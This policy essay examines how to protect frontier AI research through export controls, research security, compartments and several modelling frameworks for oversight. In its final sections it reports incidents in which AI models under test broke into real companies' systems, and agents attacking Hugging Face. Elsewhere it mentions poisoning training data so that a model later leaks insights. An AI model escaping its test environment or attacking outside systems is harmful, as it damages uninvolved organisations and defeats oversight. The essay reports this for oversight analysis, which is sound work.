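Export rules can apply on campus even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A professor can make one by explaining a controlled process to a foreign student.

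American citizens, green-card holders and refugees do not count as foreign persons, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. For everyone else, BIS looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The university needs a license only if BIS would require one to send the same technology to that country. Technology that the regulations cover but BIS hasn't put on its control list is classified as EAR99 and generally needs no license for a deemed export.

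The State Department's rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. Boston College explains that the ITAR treat a release to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship. The ITAR have a similar exemption for fundamental research, but according to terms quoted by Oklahoma State University, a university loses it if, among other things, it accepts limits on publication.

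Most university research involves no deemed exports, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, because the information is either uncontrolled or exempt.

### One team and three offers

Suppose an American professor works with two doctoral students. One is a Chinese citizen, and the other was born in China but gave up Chinese citizenship and became a Canadian citizen. The team receives three offers.

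The simplest case is a federal grant to study how to train AI models more efficiently and publish the findings. This is fundamental research, so the two students can take part without a license, and the team can discuss its results with anyone. The exemption for fundamental research covers only what the research produces. If a company lends the team a controlled chip design for its experiments, the design stays controlled, and the professor may need a license before showing it to either student.

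Because the exemption requires publication, any algorithmic insight from the grant will also reach foreign rivals. The agency is supposed to decide beforehand whether it can accept that, but nobody knows at that point which experiment will produce a valuable method. If the team found a way to halve training costs, the agency could still classify the work, but by then both students would know the method.

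The second offer is a contract that lets an agency read papers before publication. If the agency only checks for confidential data that it gave the team, the results stay outside the export rules. If it can refuse permission to publish, the results become subject to those rules until it gives permission.

Losing the exemption doesn't automatically shut out the students, because the professor needs a license only for technology that BIS controls for their countries. A general method of training language models probably isn't on the control list, so both students could probably keep working on it unless the contract excluded them. But if the project produced technical data for a weapon, the ITAR would apply and would treat the Canadian student as both Chinese and Canadian.

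For students, publishing restrictions may be a bigger problem than the license. A doctoral student normally has to write a thesis that others can read, and an agency with a veto over publication could block part of it.

In the third offer, a company will lend the team a copy of an unpublished frontier model's weights for safety research. The company made the weights, so they are an input to the research and the exclusion doesn't cover them. The students' access then depends on whether the government controls the export of weights.

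The team's own findings can stay exempt if the company reviews papers solely to make sure they don't reveal what it supplied. But if the company can also block a finding because it embarrasses the company or helps a competitor, the team has accepted a proprietary restriction. The review clause matters especially to safety researchers, because they are likely to find things the company would prefer to keep quiet.

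### Are model weights export-controlled?

The regulations controlled some model weights for about 22 months, but BIS never enforced the control. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, 2025. It added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS used the amount of training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability.

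Companies would need a license to send such weights to any other country, and BIS would by default deny applications for most countries. The rule made an exception for organizations based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, provided they took specified security measures.

BIS reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could spread them permanently. But it left out any model whose developer had published the weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one. The entry also did not cover training methods.

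The rule also exempted deemed exports from its license requirement when the recipient worked for an organization based in the United States or a listed ally. A university could therefore have shown the weights to the Chinese student if it employed him as a research assistant. It was less clear whether the exemption covered him if he was living on a scholarship and wasn't an employee. BIS may have included the exemption because AI companies would otherwise have needed licenses for many of their own foreign engineers.

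On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The rule remained in the regulations while the department worked on a replacement. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

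A new rule formally removed entry 4E091 on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Morrison Foerster paper adds that a few provisions about chips survived. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent American computing power through data centers in other countries. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS could still revise it.

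No entry on the control list now specifically covers the weights of frontier models. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the general export rules, including those on embargoed countries and prohibited users, but the Chinese student in the example would probably not need a license. Showing him the weights might not even count as a deemed export. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, which is software in the form a computer runs. The diffusion rule treated weights as technology, but without that rule, whether they count as technology is open to argument.

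Export law therefore does almost nothing to stop a university from sharing borrowed weights with its own students. Protection has to come from the company's terms or the government's contract, though such terms didn't prevent the LLaMA leak.

### Checking people instead of papers

In January 2021 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required agencies that fund research to make researchers disclose their foreign positions, funding and membership of talent programs, which foreign governments use to recruit scientists. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a security program that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel and training.

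Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which required applicants for federal research money to take security training and barred members of "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards. In 2023 the Defense Department set out a common method for reviewing the foreign ties of university researchers it plans to fund. Depending on the findings, the department can require changes to a project or reject it.

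These rules are meant to catch hidden obligations. They are compatible with the fundamental research exclusion because they don't limit what a team publishes. A professor who secretly works for a foreign laboratory could send it results months before publication, along with the failed experiments that journals rarely print. In AI, that early access could be more valuable than the published paper.

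JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, supported this approach in a 2019 study for the National Science Foundation. It recommended that universities treat a failure to disclose foreign commitments as a breach of research integrity, and that the government keep the 1985 directive instead of inventing new categories between open and classified. In a 2024 study, it advised the foundation to judge risk project by project rather than restrict whole fields.

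JASON's advice suits AI fairly well. The field ranges from reading X-rays to automated hacking, so rules covering all of it would burden much harmless work. But funders can't predict a project's discoveries by reviewing the researcher's past, and disclosure forms don't stop anyone from copying a model's weights.

### Open and restricted work in one program

DARPA has long paid for both fundamental and restricted research within a single program. In its calls for proposals, it asks each team to say whether it considers its research fundamental, and DARPA makes the final decision. A university subcontractor can do fundamental research even if the company that hired it holds a restricted contract, but the company has to explain why the university's part qualifies.

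This follows Defense Department guidance issued in May 2010 to ensure that the department would not restrict the results of fundamental research except in limited circumstances, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts for universities and companies.

In an AI program, a company could hold the weights and do restricted work on them while universities published research on training methods using models that anyone can download. This arrangement works only if the restricted part stays with the company. If the company sends a university its private test results, any restrictions on those results still apply, and the university has to decide which students may see them.

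Some universities put sensitive work in separate institutions. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory do classified research with cleared staff, away from ordinary teaching. A government could place frontier weights in laboratories like these much more easily than in a computer science department. But they are more like defense contractors than like the rest of their universities, and few doctoral students could work there.

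Universities and the government sometimes disagree about whether a project needs security restrictions. In 2024 the Justice Department sued Georgia Tech over work for the Air Force and DARPA. It alleged that a cybersecurity laboratory had failed to run antivirus software for years and that the university had reported a false score for compliance with Defense Department security requirements. Georgia Tech replied that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions and had publicized the findings itself. Its research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025, without a court ruling on who was right. Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million in 2024 over similar allegations.

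Neither case established that anyone had stolen information. But if Georgia Tech's account is correct, the two sides had worked together for years without agreeing on whether the security rules applied.

### Do secrets leak through universities?

The main historical evidence favors openness. The 1985 directive cites a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson. The study found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The directive also warned that the problem could grow as universities, industry and government worked together more closely, as they now do in the Genesis Mission.

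The Corson finding is more than 40 years old and may partly reflect how few secrets worth stealing universities had compared with weapons manufacturers. Today they have few compared with AI companies. The finding doesn't show what would happen if a government gave universities frontier weights.

Some documented transfers have also come from universities. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on drone technology for an Air Force project. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with controlled technical data. In 2008 a jury convicted him of violating arms export law, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. His case closely resembles the restricted contract in the example, except that the technology was military.

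The most ambitious attempt to find such cases was the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors pursued companies and hackers, but also many academics, who were mostly accused of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding. In late 2021 MIT Technology Review examined the cases it could identify and found that only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and that nearly 90 percent of all defendants were of Chinese heritage.

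The academic cases went badly for the government. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, also of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offenses and of lying about his ties to a Chinese talent program, not of passing on secrets. When the department ended the initiative, it acknowledged that the program had contributed to a perception of bias.

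These results are weak evidence either way about whether Chinese spies were at work in universities. Most of the academics did open research, which nobody needs to steal, and a conviction for hiding an affiliation doesn't show whether any unpublished results went to China.

Concern about foreign researchers has to be weighed against the field's dependence on them. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly 50 percent of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and suggests that a secret project might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it would want to hire. The figure comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that counted researchers worldwide and defined origin by the country of their undergraduate degree. Many of those from China work there and would never apply. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, MacroPolo put the share from China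 at about 38 percent, slightly more than the share from the United States.

Even that figure overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, since some of those counted have become American citizens. A rule that admitted green-card holders would exclude fewer still. Normally only citizens can get security clearances, so classifying university AI research would remove far more people than export rules do. Some of those researchers would probably move to unclassified research, but others might go to laboratories in China and take what they know with them.

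## Can the work be divided so that no performer holds all of it?

A government that can't trust every performer with its secrets could give each one only part of the work. The Manhattan Project tried this during the Second World War with a workforce that peaked at nearly 129,000, according to AI Frontiers, but a spy still stole the design of its bomb.

### How the Manhattan Project split up its secrets

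Scientists began the secrecy around atomic research themselves. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them to hold back sensitive papers, especially on uranium fission. The Army took over the work in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided up information much more strictly. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes two basic rules: people could have classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much of it as they needed. Where possible, employees worked in small teams that couldn't inspect or discuss each other's work.

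The Army treated its suppliers the same way. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that each reader would learn as little as possible about the whole. Firms that made equipment couldn't manufacture and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers to make the materials' purpose hard to guess. Most people on the project were laborers, and according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, most of the workforce didn't know the purpose of their work.

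Dividing the research was harder because the laboratories needed each other's results. In June 1943 Groves met Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bomb, and Arthur Compton of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange information only if it helped the work at both. The agreement named who could take part and ruled out several subjects, including production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago.

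### Where the pieces came together

Scientists at Los Alamos had to turn all these pieces into a weapon. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on their contact with the outside world but insisted that they talk freely to one another. He held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that every staff member could attend and discuss everything.

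The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that Groves objected to the Los Alamos meetings and agreed with Oppenheimer on a compromise that admitted scientists but not technicians. Groves also banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, although Los Alamos needed that information.

At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos during the war. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) compares two of them. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, worked on the circuit that set off the bomb's explosives and had a limited view of the project. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist in the British delegation, wrote reports with the head of his division and knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb, which used explosives to squeeze its core.

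Fuchs gave the plans for that bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in 1949, followed the same design, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*. The historian John Earl Haynes, quoted there, says the Soviets learned from espionage both what worked and what didn't. Fuchs kept his access after the war. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference that reviewed the wartime research on the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

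Army and FBI agents discovered Soviet spying at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories during the war, but they learned about the spying at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, after the war ended.

Stricter rules inside Los Alamos probably wouldn't have stopped Fuchs. He did calculations on implosion, so even a perfect need-to-know rule would have given him much of what he stole. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*, he had also worked on a method of enriching uranium before he moved to Los Alamos, so he arrived knowing about it.

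The leak formula shows how much the people in the middle matter. Suppose a program divides 1,000 researchers into ten compartments of 100, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year. Each compartment then has about a 10 percent chance of a leak, so on average nearly one leaks each year. If leaks are independent, the chance that all ten compartments leak in the same year is less than one in a billion.

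But somebody has to combine the parts. If another 20 people know all ten, there is a 2 percent chance each year that at least one of them leaks, and that person can give away everything. This is still far lower than the 63 percent chance of losing the whole secret if the work were not divided. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from those 20 people, and a foreign service would concentrate on them.

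A foreign service that received everything the compartments leaked would accumulate about four of the ten parts over five years, though some would be out of date.

### How ideas get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal AI insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of model weights and added six that matter more for ideas. Five of the six rely on a person's ability to say, see or remember an insight, such as coaxing it out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting it from a former employee. The sixth is planting data that causes a model trained on it to reveal insights later.

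RAND's experts rated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. They rated human routes and other noncyber risks as highly feasible for every class, especially those that depend on the defender's poor procedures. Even the weakest attackers could use some of these routes, such as former employees and deceptive messages, and some technical ones, such as exposed passwords and tampered software libraries. An amateur can succeed with these because the defender, or one of its suppliers, has already made the mistake that allows the attack.

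These ratings are the opinions of only 20 experts, three of whom specialized in human intelligence and only one in AI research. A group with more AI researchers might have worried less about spies and more about lost work. Still, the finding fits the known cases. Ding, for example, copied Google's files for 11 months using access the company had given him.

### One request at six levels of protection

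RAND recommends compartments as the main defense for insights. Its five security levels for insights match its five for weights. Compartments begin at level 2, as an informal habit of sharing only with people who need to know. Level 3 makes them formal, level 4 gives each its own encryption keys, and level 5 separates buildings and staff.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company. Its training team has developed a recipe that greatly reduces the computing needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that her team can decide what data to prioritize next. The table shows how she would get an answer, and what an attacker would get by breaking into her account or, at higher levels, her whole team's systems.

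| Protection | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| Level 1: ordinary security | She opens the training team's files | The whole recipe, which any employee's account would also provide |
| Level 2: informal need-to-know | Her manager asks, and the training team's leader sends a summary | The summary and her own team's files |
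| Level 3: formal compartments | A cleared researcher writes a sanitized summary and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but a series of requests to other teams would raise an alarm |
| Level 4: separate encryption | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique hidden marker | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her |
| Level 5: separate buildings | An office relays her request, and staff carry the summary over on a storage device under a two-person rule | The same, with no network connection to the training team |

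The step to level 2 brings the biggest improvement and is the cheapest of the four. Above level 2, the attacker gets roughly the same material from the data team, and the stricter controls mainly make it harder to reach anything else. At level 5, a foreign intelligence service would need a separate operation against each compartment, so its costs would rise with the number of compartments.

The example favors compartments because the attacker starts outside the training team. A spy on that team would have the recipe at every level, as Fuchs had the implosion design. Extra approvals and searches at the door might stop him from carrying out files, but he could memorize a short recipe. The summary may also be worth stealing, since it could spare a rival some experiments.

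A government that divides work among separate companies gets part of level 5 from the start, because the companies already have their own buildings, networks and staff. But it would also have to stop them from sharing vendors. At level 5, RAND wants the most sensitive compartments to use different vendors, so that one compromised vendor is less likely to expose them all. The Mercor breach is an example of the risk of sharing one. Level 5 also bars people from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once and treats transfers between them as rare events that need a formal review, which would be hard to enforce on researchers who are free to change employers.

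### Which parts of a frontier model can be separated?

A program that divides work on a frontier model would probably split it into the five parts below. Each performer needs to know something about the others' work.

| Part | What a separate performer could do | What it would learn about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect, clean and label training material | What the model does badly, if it helps choose what to collect next |
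| Architecture | Try out designs on small models | Which designs the full-size model confirmed |
| Training infrastructure | Build and run the computing clusters | The model's structure, if it tunes the software for speed |
| Post-training | Improve a trained model with human ratings and examples | The model's abilities, and its weights if it works on the file directly |
| Evaluation | Test the model through an interface | The model's weaknesses and how to get around its safeguards |

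Data collection is the easiest part to hand out, because a company can label medical images without knowing anything about the model that will be trained on them. Outsiders can also evaluate a model through an interface, at least with tests that need only its answers.

Architecture and infrastructure are harder to separate because many efficiency methods depend on both. Engineers who spread a model across thousands of chips need to know how its parts fit together. Post-training requires the trained model, so a performer doing this work must either hold the weights or send its instructions to whoever holds them.

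The finished weights are the hardest part to divide because they combine the results of everyone's work in one file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them. Few people need direct access to the file, but those who have it hold the whole model.

Short ideas are also hard to divide, because they have no useful parts. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to steal whole, and splitting it among teams makes theft harder still. But the experts at RAND's workshop thought someone could learn an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism from an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Compartments can limit how many people know such an idea, but each of those people knows all of it.

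### Could several organizations train one model between them?

In principle, organizations could divide even the weights. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. Frontier models are too large for one chip, so developers already spread the layers over many chips, usually in one data center. Two organizations could each keep half the layers on their own chips, and neither would hold all the weights.

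Splitting a model between two organizations is difficult because of the data they have to exchange during training. Suppose the model is cut at a point where it represents each token by 16,384 two-byte numbers, as in Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and that it trains on 15 trillion tokens. For each token, the first organization has to send about 33 kilobytes forward, and the second has to send the same amount back so that the first can adjust its half's weights. The total is about a million terabytes. Over a 90-day run, the connection would have to carry about one terabit per second continuously.

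Two large cloud companies could probably set up such a connection, but ordinary university teams could not. Ten performers, each with a tenth of the layers, would need nine such connections, and a failure at any one of them could stop the run. Compressing the data would reduce the traffic but might make the model somewhat worse.

Giving each organization different layers of a model would not separate the work completely, because each could try to train replacements for the layers it lacked, which would probably cost less than training a whole model from scratch. The organizations would also have to cooperate every time someone used the finished model. Splitting a stored model file among custodians is simpler, but someone still has to combine the pieces before the model can run.

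Developers have trained models over ordinary internet connections, though the models were far smaller than frontier models. In the most common method, each participant trains a complete copy of the model and the participants regularly combine their results. This divides the computing but gives every participant the weights, so for secrecy it is closer to running parallel projects than to dividing the work.

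### Compartments inside AI companies

OpenAI lets employees work only on projects for which they have clearance, a form of compartmentalization it calls "tenting". The Financial Times reported the practice in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved an internet connection.

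OpenAI's tents separate one project from another, but the people inside a tent may know most of what matters about their project. The arrangement is therefore more like Los Alamos than like the factories that supplied it. It would have limited what the hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 could read, but not what a member of the Strawberry team could take.

OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was allegedly distilled from ChatGPT, although tenting doesn't protect against distillation. The accounts of tenting don't show whether it has reduced leaks or slowed research.

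AI tools could unintentionally undo compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files might show one team's secrets to another. If a company trains an assistant on its internal documents, the assistant's weights may combine information that the compartments were meant to separate. RAND recommends controlling the use of insights as training data from level 2 up. At level 4, it would also bar staff who handle sensitive insights from using other companies' cloud-based coding assistants.

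### What compartments cost

Scientists on the Manhattan Project complained about the delays. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month. He said the security policy had a "morbidly depressing" effect on him and was like doing a difficult job with three hands tied behind his back. In December 1942, Compton suggested exempting more senior people from the restrictions.

Leo Szilard made the most serious claim. He told a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if compartments had not kept scientists from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. This is hard to test because the project also had to build enormous enrichment plants. Groves wrote in his memoirs that compartments instead made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. Both men were defending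 positions they had taken during the war.

Szilard also argued that compartments weren't very successful because important information gradually got through anyway. Carelessness probably contributed to the leaks, since night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about 30 unsecured documents a week. British officials who came to the United States in late 1942 found that the Americans also used the compartment rules as an excuse to withhold information from an ally. Competing companies in an AI program would be tempted to do the same.

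Duplicated effort is harder to document, because teams that can't compare notes may never discover that they did the same work. Duplication is likely to matter in AI, where much of the useful knowledge is about failed experiments. Compartments can keep a project's own teams from learning about each other's mistakes, including the kind that Fuchs's spying helped the Soviet Union avoid repeating from the Manhattan Project. Each new compartment also adds relationships to manage. Ten teams form 45 pairs that might need to exchange results, and 100 teams form 4,950.

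RAND doesn't estimate how much research would slow down. Its experts generally agreed that the strictest measures would improve security but be expensive. They disagreed mainly about whether the benefits were worth the cost in a particular organization.

Compartments can also hide dangers from the people who face them. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, went to Oak Ridge to check the safety of the uranium plant. The staff were handling uranium in solution, but they had not been told enough about how a bomb worked to know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of uranium to start a chain reaction. An accident could have killed people nearby.

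Army officers wanted to give a plant's staff safety rules without explaining them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. In his account, quoted on the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013), he told the officers that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were "fully informed as to how it works", and they agreed to let him explain.

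A safety tester in a divided AI program could be in a similar position. If the post-training team has trained the model on questions like those in the test, a good score might reflect only that training, and a tester who doesn't know about it could misread the result. Los Alamos could send Feynman because its physicists already understood the danger, but the people at the center of a frontier AI project may not yet know which facts the testers need.

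## Does spreading the work make safety oversight harder?

Compartments can keep safety testers from learning what they need to know. Having many performers also makes oversight harder in other ways, even when everyone is free to talk. More organizations can take a dangerous step on their own, they may cut corners to beat one another, and inspectors have to cover them all. But rivals have reasons to point out each other's failures, and a single national project would have no domestic rivals.

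### When any one performer can act alone

Suppose five well-meaning companies each have a model that is good at finding software flaws, and each must decide whether to publish its model's weights. If four decide that publishing is too dangerous and the fifth disagrees, the fifth will still publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When anyone in a group can take a step alone, the group takes it more often than it should, even if everyone means well.

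In their model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an actor takes a harmful step with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The leak formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, then gives the chance that at least one of the N actors takes it.

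If a harmful step has a value of V = −1, and actors' errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16 percent chance of wrongly taking the step. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to almost exactly 50 percent with four actors and 82 percent with ten.

The curse is reversed when every member of a group must agree, because any one of them can then block a good step, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. So the decision rule matters at least as much as the number of actors. The table applies the model to five performers, with V = −1 for the harmful step and V = +1 for the good one.

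| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One of the five decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote among five people does much better than a single decision-maker, because three of them have to make the same mistake for the group to get the answer wrong. In this model, having many performers is dangerous if each can act alone, but useful if they decide together.

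Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the curse. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If they can't, each can correct for the curse privately by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favorably. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the winner is often the person who overestimated the prize the most. In one version of the model, a lone actor can act on any estimate above zero, but two actors should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1.

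The actors can also defer to a law, a vote or an agreed decision-maker, whatever they privately think. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could settle the safety questions together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

Secrecy interferes with most of these remedies. Performers in separate compartments can't pool their evidence, and to apply the auction-style correction they must know roughly how many others could take the same step. A secret program with many performers would therefore have to rely on a rule, such as a contract term that forbids releasing weights without the program's approval. A vote among the performers might not be a good substitute, because organizations that thought the technology too dangerous may never have built it, so the voters would lean toward optimism.

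The model also assumes that errors are independent. If all five performers trust the same safety test, they may all make the same mistake. It is then less likely that only one performer will act recklessly, but a majority vote also offers much less protection.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own advice to conform to the group's judgment. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed the advice, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who did harm, and that a vote that included the public might have supported him. In an AI program, it is probably sensible to forbid lone decisions about releasing models but protect people who report dangers.

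### Racing

The curse can arise even when no performer is selfish, but performers also compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

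A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The question is where the teams settle, at a point where none of them would gain by changing its own level of safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster at that point is:

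1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk, and the risk falls as skill counts for more relative to cutting corners (a higher μ). The table uses e = 1 and μ = 2, and this value of μ means the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
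|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

The finding about the number of teams has an exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

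Lowering enmity can reduce the risk more than lowering the number of teams. If five teams that know only their own capability had an enmity of 0.25 instead of 1, the risk would fall from 67 to 17 percent. Merging them into two teams with enmity still at 1 would lower it only to 33 percent. A government could reduce enmity by promising every performer a share in the result, such as access to the winning model. ARPA's habit of ending most projects early raises enmity, since a team that falls behind loses its funding. This does little harm in the Genesis Mission, which isn't building frontier models, but it would be a risky way to fund frontier models.

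The model is a thought experiment with no data behind it. In it, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real laboratory can have an accident before anyone wins. Counting those accidents would make extra teams look worse.

The result about information also complicates oversight, because outsiders want to know how fast each developer is moving. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which evaluates frontier models, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

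The racing model gives that argument some support when the information is about capability. It doesn't cover information about failures, which could make every team more careful. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a report that an AI model broke into a real company also shows rivals how capable that AI model is.

### Do rivals make each other safer?

Forethought points out that competition can improve safety as well as harm it. Rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products, provided customers want them and can tell the difference. Merging the projects would remove people with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, so a single project could hide its mistakes more easily. Merging also wouldn't end racing altogether, because teams inside the project could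 compete and the project might still be racing China.

In the best example of rivals as examiners, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models in August 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic reported worrying behavior in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models did less well when testers tried to get past their trained-in safeguards.

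But these tests depended on both companies' consent. The companies tested models that were already public and relaxed some safeguards for each other. Soon afterward, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A rival can examine the products it can buy, but many of the risks arise in unreleased models and their training, which it can't see.

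### One tester for four developers

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that a model under test had entered real organizations' computer systems. Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta's case involved Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic's case also involved Irregular.

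*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Google and OpenAI to the list and reports that Irregular regards all four cases as one issue. The OpenAI case appears to be separate from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Irregular's chief executive blames an error in setting up the tests and says the company fixed it the same day (*Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, EconoTimes, 2026).

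Four competing developers thus had a safety check fail for the same reason. Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of the few companies that do this work, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. If a government added performers without adding testers, more performers would depend on the same few companies, so there would be fewer independent safety tests than performers.

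One advantage of sharing a tester was that Irregular could see that the cases were connected. It told all four developers in late July. The public had to wait for each developer's announcement, and these came out over seven weeks, with Google's last. Irregular published its own account on August 14 without saying how many tests had ended in a real break-in. It had earlier declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients.

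A tester has customers to protect, and each developer knows only about its own incidents, so nobody has both complete information and a reason to publish it. A government could require performers and their contractors to report every incident to one office, as American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs must already report accidental releases.

Some evidence also supports Forethought's side. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). A single national project would have had no rival's disclosure to prompt such a search.

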